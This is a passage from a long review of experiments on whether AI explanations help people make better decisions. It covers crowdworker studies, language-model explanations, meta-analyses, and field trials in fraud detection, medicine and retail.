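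Doing better than a person working alone is a lower standard than synergy, which Fok and Weld look for. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it augmentation. If H, AI and HAI are the scores of the person, the AI and the two together,

augmentation: HAI > H

synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

In one example, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. This is augmentation without synergy, because people did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. With the same experimental setup, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 90 percent. This is synergy, because the combination did better than either alone. Neither result shows that an explanation helped, because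 people might have done just as well with only the AI's prediction.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the experiments in which explanations had helped all used an AI more accurate than its users. In such experiments, anything that makes people follow the AI more often improves their decisions, as the random heatmaps in Lai and Tan's study showed. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that an explanation could help only by showing people when to follow the AI.

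The participants were 1,626 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84 percent of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65 percent of the time. About 100 people in each condition passed the screening and finished. After each decision, they found out whether they had been right. For the reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer and a bonus for exceeding 90 percent accuracy, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

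The baseline group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. This makes it harder for an explanation to show a benefit if it only helps people notice that the AI is unsure, because the confidence percentage can already show them that. Other groups also saw the case for the AI's answer, the case for its top two answers, or an "adaptive" version that gave both cases only when the AI's confidence was low. For reviews, the case consisted of words that LIME highlighted. For LSAT questions, no program could yet write a reasonable explanation, so one of the researchers prepared arguments of up to two sentences, including arguments for wrong answers.

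On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent with the AI's prediction and confidence, and 88 percent when highlights supporting the AI's answer were added. On all three tasks, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing confidence alone. This fits the near-zero values that Guo and colleagues later calculated for the explanations of the reviews.

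On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw the case for the AI's answer accepted it more often, whether it was right or wrong. They therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which left the average unchanged. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5 percent. Most people could recognize those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen the AI make obvious errors learned to rely on it less.

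Accuracy did not change significantly when a researcher chose the highlighted phrases for the reviews by hand to make the explanations better. Yet on beer reviews, 70 percent of people who saw the hand-picked adaptive highlights said that the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. The LSAT arguments suggest that better explanations might not be enough because a good writer can make a convincing short case for a wrong answer, and the reader may be unable to tell it from a convincing case for the right one.

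The adaptive explanations came closer to working. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as Bansal and colleagues had hoped. But people who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one themselves, and overall accuracy didn't improve.

A later experiment found the same pattern among people with relevant training. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73 percent of cases where the AI was right, but made decisions worse where it was wrong.

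### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute such disappointing results partly to the choice of tasks. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, often without being aware of it. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer. Judging beer reviews seems to be such a task, because a careful person still has to read the text around the highlighted words, and reading is most of the work.

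The five studies, with 731 online participants, used mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80 percent of the time, about as often as people did in pilot tests. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn path had no clear effect on overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where a drawn path saves the most effort, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. They were also more accurate overall in an exploratory analysis.

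The form of the explanation also affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Some participants got the path in words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the path drawn, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

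Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance without any extra device to make people think. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because every wrong answer came with a path that was visibly wrong. When LIME highlights words in support of a wrong verdict, those words do appear in the review, and nothing marks them as a mistake. A program that can turn the path blue at a wall has also detected its own error, so it could withhold the answer instead. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that few people will ever use an AI to solve mazes. A more realistic case is the encyclopedia sentence in Fok and Weld's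 example, which a reader can check much faster than she could find the fact herself.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can generate a whole argument for its answer, which might give people more to check than highlighted words do. Cohen and colleagues tested this in three studies, including the one with 100 students and visual puzzles.

In the smallest study, 27 students tried puzzles of the same kind. For each puzzle they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw a heatmap or a written explanation, and they could change their answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale after they saw the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made students more confident without making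 them more accurate. This design may understate the potential benefit of explanations, since the students had already settled on an answer before they saw the explanation.

With the 100 students, Cohen and colleagues also measured how often people recovered from the AI's mistakes by rejecting its answer and choosing the right one. Students with written explanations recovered from 16.2 percent of mistakes, and students with probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent. Each group had only 20 students, who each saw four mistakes, so the difference is between 13 and 30 recoveries out of a possible 80. A test across the four kinds of help gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The two groups were also correcting the mistakes of different models. Attributing the difference to the written explanations would require a larger experiment with a single model.

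Students could have made better use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a simple rule would have got 69.5 percent of answers right, nine percentage points more than the students who saw the probabilities. The rule accepts the AI's answer if its highest probability is far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. The researchers applied it only to answers they had already collected, so it might do worse with new students.

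The last study used LSAT questions and had very different results. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right about six of them.

| What students saw | Correct answers | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
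| Prediction and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students given ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 24 points higher than students given only its predictions, and they were the only group to do better than ChatGPT-5 itself. They also corrected more of its mistakes than any other group, so greater deference can't explain their higher scores. They still missed more than half of its mistakes.

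The experiment doesn't establish synergy, because no group answered the questions alone, and some students might have beaten 60 percent without help. The evidence on recovery is also weaker than it appears, because the paper reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for both accuracy and recovery. Two different measures would be very unlikely to give identical values, so one of them is probably a copying error. This matters little for accuracy, where the gap is large, but more for recovery, where the gap between ChatGPT-5's explanations and the expert's is only 38 against 29 out of 80.

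Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions because both are verbal, while applying a written explanation to a picture takes extra mental work. The maze studies fit this idea, since written directions did not help participants but a drawn path did. But the two tasks also differed in the AI model and in the quality of the other kinds of help. For example, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities were a poor guide to when it was wrong.

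In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called ratings of trust, confidence and clarity "poor predictors of human-AI team performance". The revised abstract omits this claim. That seems right, because on the LSAT questions, students gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT-5's explanations, which also helped them most.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, examined whether the persuasiveness of a language model's explanations matters. Their 320 online participants read a short profile and predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was right about 70 percent of the time. Three quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

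None of the explanation styles had a significant effect on people's accuracy (p = .44), though Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower it. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in how often people followed the AI. The researchers had predicted that this effect would grow with persuasiveness, but it seemed to fade with the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. None of the styles changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

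Following this AI more often should raise accuracy unless much of the extra agreement is with its mistakes. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of it was. For example, if an AI is right 70 percent of the time, following three percentage points more of its correct predictions and seven points more of its incorrect ones leaves accuracy unchanged.

Thirty percent of participants who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, as were 31 percent of those who saw neutral explanations, compared with 23 percent of those who saw either persuasive style. This difference was not statistically significant. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, a delay that accuracy scores don't measure.

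The contrast with the LSAT questions may arise because a reader can check an argument about a logic question by looking for a flaw in it. An explanation that a student will pass because she studies for several hours a week may be sensible and still accompany a wrong prediction, because nothing in her profile shows for certain whether she will pass. This would also explain a result in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, in which a language model's recommendations improved the decisions of people screening real entries to a social-impact competition. Adding the model's written explanations made them follow its advice more often but did not improve their decisions any further.

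Developers can also train a language model to write explanations that help people make decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen 3.6, an Alibaba model, trained on data about how people decided after reading explanations. In a randomized experiment, people who read its explanations made correct decisions 63.7 percent of the time, over 8 percent better than with explanations from other training methods, including one that relies on another AI's judgment of what is good. The result supports measuring people's decisions even while a model is in training.

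### What the pooled experiments show

Since results vary so much with the task, researchers have also combined experiments in meta-analyses. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the full set included 370 effect sizes. Each is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

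On average, people with an AI did much better than people alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone (synergy, *g* = −0.23). Synergy was positive (0.46) when people were better than the AI and negative (−0.54) when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

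Explanations made no significant difference. The augmentation effect was 0.62 where people saw an explanation and 0.65 where they didn't, and the synergy effects were −0.25 and −0.21 respectively. These results are evidence against a large average benefit. But the comparison is often between experiments with different tasks and AI systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations as well as a comparison with a group shown only the AI's prediction. A zero average could also result from explanations helping on some tasks and doing harm on others.

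In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for one such difference. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each decision. When people had both explanations and this feedback, the synergy effect was 0.30 (interval −0.18 to 0.48). When they had explanations without feedback, it was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

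The idea that feedback makes explanations more helpful is plausible but far from established. None of the experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, and only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Berger and colleagues also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, whereas the original analysis lists 142. Feedback doesn't guarantee that explanations will help, either. Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues both told people the right answer after every decision, and neither team found that explanations raised accuracy. A bank couldn't give such quick feedback on loan decisions, because borrowers take months or years to repay or default.

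Explanations may also teach people something they use later. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, studied this with 628 people who chose exercises for others. The usual explanations listed the reasons for the AI's choice. Contrastive explanations compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made, and covered only their differences. People who saw contrastive explanations became better at deciding on their own than people who saw the usual kind, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. An experiment that only measured decisions made with the AI's help would have missed this benefit. The researchers don't know how long it lasts.

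In October 2026 a second meta-analysis gave a more favorable result for explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers. This meta-analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators, and shares very few papers with the earlier one.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
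| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |
| Augmentation where the AI explained | Not significantly different | Greater (p = .002) |

The two analyses may have found different results on explanations because the technology changed. Many of the older explanations were highlights or lists of features, while a language model can give the steps of an argument, which helped students with LSAT questions. The newer analysis also has five times as many effect sizes, so it can detect smaller differences. Its written results give the p-value for explanations but not the size of the difference, and with so much data, even a small benefit can produce a low p-value.

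Another possibility is that explanations lead people to follow the AI more. In the newer analysis, augmentation was greater when the AI was better at the task than people. People working with such an AI can raise their scores just by deferring to it more often. Synergy would be better evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes, but Vaccaro and colleagues report a link with explanations only for augmentation.

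The paper describes its analysis of explanations as exploratory. It tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, which increases the chance that at least one feature will look important by accident. This is probably not the most serious problem, since a p-value of .002 would remain significant after the simplest correction for about two dozen tests.

The more serious problem is that Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature of the experiments separately, even though the features overlap. Crowdworkers, for example, benefited less from AI than other participants did. If experiments with explanations happened to recruit fewer crowdworkers, explanations would appear to help even if they had no effect. The same could happen if those experiments used better models or easier tasks. Random assignment prevents this within a single experiment, but the comparison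 across the 420 papers was not randomized.

The automation adds some uncertainty. A separate AI agent checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83 percent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. These checks provide less assurance about whether the agents correctly recorded which AI systems had given an explanation. This may be hard to decide for a chatbot, because its ordinary answers often include reasons.

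### What crowdworkers can't show about adoption

In the 2024 meta-analysis, 164 of the 370 effect sizes came from experiments on crowdworkers, and students took part in many of the other experiments. Results from these groups may not apply in a bank or a hospital. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that raising the reward from one cent to 50 cents changed how many wrong answers people accepted, so a loan officer whose job depends on her decisions might also behave differently. She might check more carefully because a mistake would have worse consequences for her, or less carefully because she has 60 applications to get through that day.

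Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong. Students in Cohen and colleagues' larger studies saw four wrong answers out of ten, which made mistakes common enough to study. Someone whose AI makes one mistake in 200 cases has much less reason to keep reading its explanations, and a 15-minute experiment can't show whether she would still read them after six months.

These experiments also can't show whether people would choose to use an explanation. The researcher decides who sees one, and participants can't turn it off, ask for another kind or go back to the software they had before.

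The experiments bear more on whether anyone is justified in relying on an explanation. They give a bank good reason not to assume that its officers will catch more of the model's mistakes just because the software gives reasons. But they don't show how well the bank's own explanations will work for the people who receive them. Only 35 percent of the crowdworkers Bansal and colleagues recruited for the LSAT questions passed the screening and completed the task, whereas a bank can't screen out applicants who misread its letters.

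## Trials with professionals doing their own work

A loan officer has knowledge that a crowdworker lacks. She may also have private information, such as from a phone call with the applicant, that isn't in the model's data. An explanation could help her combine what she knows with the model's output. For example, it could show that the model has already counted an irregular income, so that she doesn't mark the applicant down for it again. But her expertise may also make the explanation redundant, and reading it takes time away from her other applications. Approving a loan that defaults may also cost the bank much more than refusing a customer who would have repaid.

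Even a trial with professionals can't show whether explanations help unless it also tests the model without them. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, criticize a 2018 study in which five anesthesiologists reviewed records of past operations for signs that a patient's blood oxygen would fall. The anesthesiologists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with neither, but none of them saw the model's warnings without the explanations.

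### Detecting payment fraud

Two trials at the same online retailer made this comparison. A model gives each order a risk score. The software approves most orders and declines the riskiest, and human analysts review the ones in between.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial, in which three professional analysts who already used the system reviewed 1,300 past orders from this uncertain range. They saw only the order details for 200 orders, and also saw the model's score for another 200. For the remaining 900, they saw the details, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, shown in red if they pushed the score toward fraud and in green if they pushed it away.

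The analysts were right 62 percent of the time with the order details alone but only 51 percent with the score added. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57 and 60 percent. The score seemed to mislead the analysts, and the explanations seemed to reverse part of that effect.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected that the first trial's design had produced this pattern. Half of the orders were fraudulent, compared with about 15 percent of those analysts normally review. The trial also counted all mistakes equally and made analysts approve or decline every order, whereas at work they could pass a suspicious one to a senior colleague.

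The second trial used the same three analysts, the normal fraud rate and 500 orders in each of seven conditions. Two of the conditions had placebic explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions:

share lost = [ Σ over blocked legitimate orders of (β + δλ)v + Σ over approved frauds of αv ] / Σ over all legitimate orders of (1 + λ)v

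Here *v* is the value of an order, and the customer's expected future spending is λ = 3 times that value. If an analyst blocks a legitimate order, the retailer has a β = 0.5 chance of losing the sale and a δ = 0.1 chance of losing the future spending. Approving a fraudulent order costs α = 3 times the order's value. For a $100 order, blocking a legitimate order therefore costs $80 on average, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

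| What analysts saw | First trial: correct | First trial: seconds | Second trial: correct | Second trial: revenue lost | Second trial: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
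| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the second trial, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Compared with the score alone, none of the explanations significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, and the real explanations did no better than the random ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts.

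The two trials disagree less about explanations than this contrast suggests, because neither established that explanations helped people who already had the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first trial attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The trials differ most clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first trial and raised it in the second.

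The fraud rate accounts for part of the change. Jesus and colleagues reported how often analysts caught frauds and how often they blocked legitimate orders, so accuracy can be recalculated for a 15 percent fraud rate. It would be 77 percent with order details alone, 78 to 80 percent with the three explainers, and 72 percent with the score alone. Order details alone would drop from first to fourth of the five conditions, and the score alone would still be last. This assumes that analysts would behave the same way if fraud were rarer.

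The choice of measure also matters. At a 15 percent fraud rate, someone who approved every order would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, that policy would lose about 13 percent of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points, mainly because analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders. Blocking a legitimate order loses less money than approving a fraudulent one, so the effect on revenue was small and not statistically significant.

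The speed figures depend on an assumption by Amarasinghe and colleagues that every order an analyst passed to a senior colleague led to a correct decision and took ten extra minutes. Analysts passed on 5.9 percent of orders without the score and 2.2 percent with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. The ten extra minutes explain only about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added, so most of that delay was time the analysts themselves spent.

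The second trial changed so much at once that the effect of each change is unknown. The more realistic fraud rate also left only about 75 frauds in each condition. Analysts caught 49 percent of them with the score alone and between 30 and 41 percent with any kind of explanation, real or placebo. The differences were not statistically significant, but with so few frauds the trial could have missed a real and expensive effect.

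The analysts' opinions would have been a poor guide to choosing an explainer. They liked LIME least in the first trial, probably because its explanations repeated the same features, one of which appeared in 90 percent of them. In the second trial, they rated the available information as high quality for 68 percent of orders with LIME, compared with 54 percent with the score alone. LIME's rating was the highest of any explainer, but so was its revenue loss.

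Part of the problem may be that most orders contain little for an explanation to highlight. Martin and colleagues compared the features in these explanations with those analysts considered important. The two matched more closely for fraudulent orders than for legitimate ones, because when analysts saw no sign of fraud, they considered all the features about equally important.

### Matching papers to reviewers

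Explaining the model may also be the wrong kind of help. Editors of scientific journals have to find reviewers for each paper, and software gives them a score for how closely each candidate's past work resembles it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, tested what else the software could show them. Recruiting editors would have been difficult, so they instead gave 271 online participants a summary of a news story and three minutes to decide which of three articles it summarized.

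On the hard questions, the three articles covered the same subject and differed only in small details.

| What participants saw | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and automatic summary of each article | 36.7% |
| Scores and passages resembling the summary | 58.6% |

People who saw the matching passages were also faster, taking 32.9 seconds on a hard question compared with 41.7 for people who saw only the scores. Most participants in every group with highlights said the highlights helped, including the two groups that did worse than people without any.

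SHAP had little chance of helping here, because the article with the highest score was the right one on only a third of the hard questions, no better than guessing. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would only have shown how the model reached a useless score. In one example, about a volcano in Chile, the detail that identified the right article was that rivers had risen. SHAP did not visibly highlight this detail, but the other method did because it compared the article directly with the summary and ignored how the model had calculated its score.

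However, the test favored that method. Kim and colleagues had added a detail from the correct article to the summary by hand so that each question had one right answer. A method that searches the articles for each sentence of the summary is well suited to finding such a detail. An editor has a less definite question, such as whether someone who works on optimization theory could review a paper on training neural networks, and there may be no single passage that answers it.

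### Diagnosing patients

Regulators have recommended explanations to help clinicians catch a model's errors. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues tested whether they do in a trial published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states and gave them descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

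Clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points on its own and by 9.1 with heatmaps. The difference between those two losses, 2.3 points after rounding, was not significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore doesn't rule out some protection from heatmaps, but even the top of that interval is well below the 11.3 points that clinicians lost.

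In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap makes this hard because it shows which parts of an image the model used as evidence, but not what it inferred from them. A clinician who sees color over the lungs may assume that the model detected the same thing she did.

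Heatmaps added little in another trial too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The difference between the prediction alone and the prediction with a heatmap was not significant.

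Explanations did better in a larger trial with brain scans. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 participants to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. The participants read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

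*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial of annotated AI advice with 50 radiologists, along with other doctors and trainees. When the annotated advice was accurate, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (interval 1.49 to 2.28). Someone who is normally right 75 percent of the time would then be right about 85 percent of the time. The annotations reduced underreliance (rejecting the AI's advice when it is right), and participants rated annotated advice as more useful than the prediction alone.

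This figure doesn't measure how much the annotations contributed, because it compares annotated advice with no AI at all. It also seems to cover only the cases where the advice was right. The evidence that the annotations themselves helped is the drop in underreliance. That effect is plausible because a radiologist can check the marked spot for blood, which makes the annotations more like a path drawn through a maze than a heatmap of a model's attention.

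Gaube and colleagues conclude that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. But the AI was right in 80 percent of cases, so participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. With a less accurate AI, overreliance could be the bigger problem.

Written explanations from language models have had mixed results with clinicians. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 trial in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer, which gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning.

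Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason also raised its own accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. That increase could account for up to five of the 7.2 points, even if the radiologists learned nothing from the reasoning. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave no significant benefit over working without AI, although doctors routinely reason this way.

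*Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a trial in which 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays. Written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI, and adding heatmaps to the text reduced this overreliance.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared professionals with the public. The participants were 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases from photographs. Everyone saw an AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation from a language model.

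| Change in the public's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that most improved the public's accuracy when the AI was right also reduced it most when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was correct on 10 of every 12 pictures.

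The physicians did best with the prediction alone, as HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) also notes in its report on the *Nature Medicine* version. Digital Health Insights adds that the language model's explanations did not significantly change their accuracy but brought their confidence closer to it. That could help in practice if it leads physicians to refer the right patients to a specialist.

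Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient to the AI's mistakes, and Xu told MIT IMES that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The comparison between physicians and the public is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians' accuracy had less room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much. The public, choosing between two answers, started at about 70 percent. Xu and colleagues also caution that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

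The physicians also passed up a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79 percent of their cases, but even after they saw its prediction, their first diagnosis was right in only about a third. Like the clinicians reading brain scans, they might have gained more from reasons to accept good advice than from protection against bad advice.

### Stocking a fashion chain

Companies often add explanations in the hope that staff will accept a model's recommendations more readily. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment that tested this at a large multinational fashion company, where employees decide how many products to send to each store. The employees used either an interpretable model or an uninterpretable one that performed about as well. When they felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more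 recommendations from the uninterpretable model and made better decisions with it.

DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 people at the company, ten of whom made these decisions. They used the interviews to develop the idea of "overconfident troubleshooting", in which employees who could see how the interpretable model worked thought they understood the underlying process better than they did, and overruled recommendations they should have accepted. According to MIT Sloan, the other model was harder to question.

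The interviews also suggested that one reason to accept the uninterpretable model was that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. An employee unsure what to send could rely on the judgment of people with similar experience. The colleagues' involvement may therefore explain some of the difference in acceptance. The experiment also compared two different models, rather than one model with and without an explanation, so it doesn't show that removing explanations from an existing system would make people accept it.

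Still, the result contradicts the simple claim that explanations drive adoption. Being able to inspect a model gives people reasons to reject its advice as well as to accept it. Rejecting the advice is a mistake only when the model is right and the employee is wrong. If the fashion company's model had been poor, troubleshooting might have saved the company money.

Clearer information did increase acceptance of a pricing tool at Zara, another fashion retailer. IESE Business School describes a study in which Zara gave managers who used the tool clearer feedback on the revenue from their own decisions. The managers who had overruled the tool most often then began to follow it more. The feedback explained the results of their decisions, not how the tool worked, so this finding is compatible with what happened at the other fashion company.

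### The cost and reach of these trials

Getting access may be a bigger obstacle to trials with professionals than the time the professionals spend. The analysts in the second fraud trial spent about 45 hours in total on all 3,500 orders, excluding the assumed ten-minute penalties and the time they took to answer questions. It was harder to get access, because the researchers needed a company that would share its records, its model and its entire staff of fraud analysts. Jabbour and colleagues could recruit hundreds of clinicians because they used a survey, but it ran from April 2022 to January 2023, and the clinicians treated no patients.

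Good trials are also rare. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, or 15.7 percent of its total, at low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous had 118 participants, none of them experts.

The results of a trial with three people might not hold for another team. In interviews after the second fraud trial, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another checked explanations carefully against the order. Either habit could have shifted the average. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found similar variation among clinicians who estimated the stage of a pregnancy from images. Some did worse with explanations than without. A hospital that relied on the average could give everyone a display that makes some of its staff perform worse.

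The AI tested in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial is published. Gaube and colleagues collected their data in 2023, and the dermatology and radiology trials used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI first released that year. Newer models are more accurate, so clinicians would see fewer wrong explanations, but the wrong ones might be harder to recognize.

Even the fraud trials, which came closest to ordinary work, left out parts of the job. The analysts reviewed past orders, so no customer lost a purchase because of their mistakes. One analyst found the experiment less stressful than live reviewing because there were fewer orders to review in the time available. At work, managers talk to the analysts about the cases they got wrong, but the analysts received no such feedback during the trial. Feedback might have taught them when to use the explanations or convinced them to stop reading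 them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving analysts a practice period and a performance review with each explainer, and measuring only the decisions they make afterward.

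## What users say they need, and why explanations miss it

Most trials measure how an existing explainer affects its users. In other studies, researchers ask people what they would want to know about an AI system. Most of these studies are small sets of interviews or surveys. They can uncover a need that researchers had overlooked, but they can't show that meeting it would improve anyone's decisions.

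### Questions people might ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treated an explanation as an answer to a question, much as van Fraassen did. They interviewed 20 designers at IBM who worked on AI products, mainly for analytics and decision support. Designers are a sensible group to ask because they have to find out what users need and then negotiate with engineers over what is possible. But they could only report users' needs secondhand.

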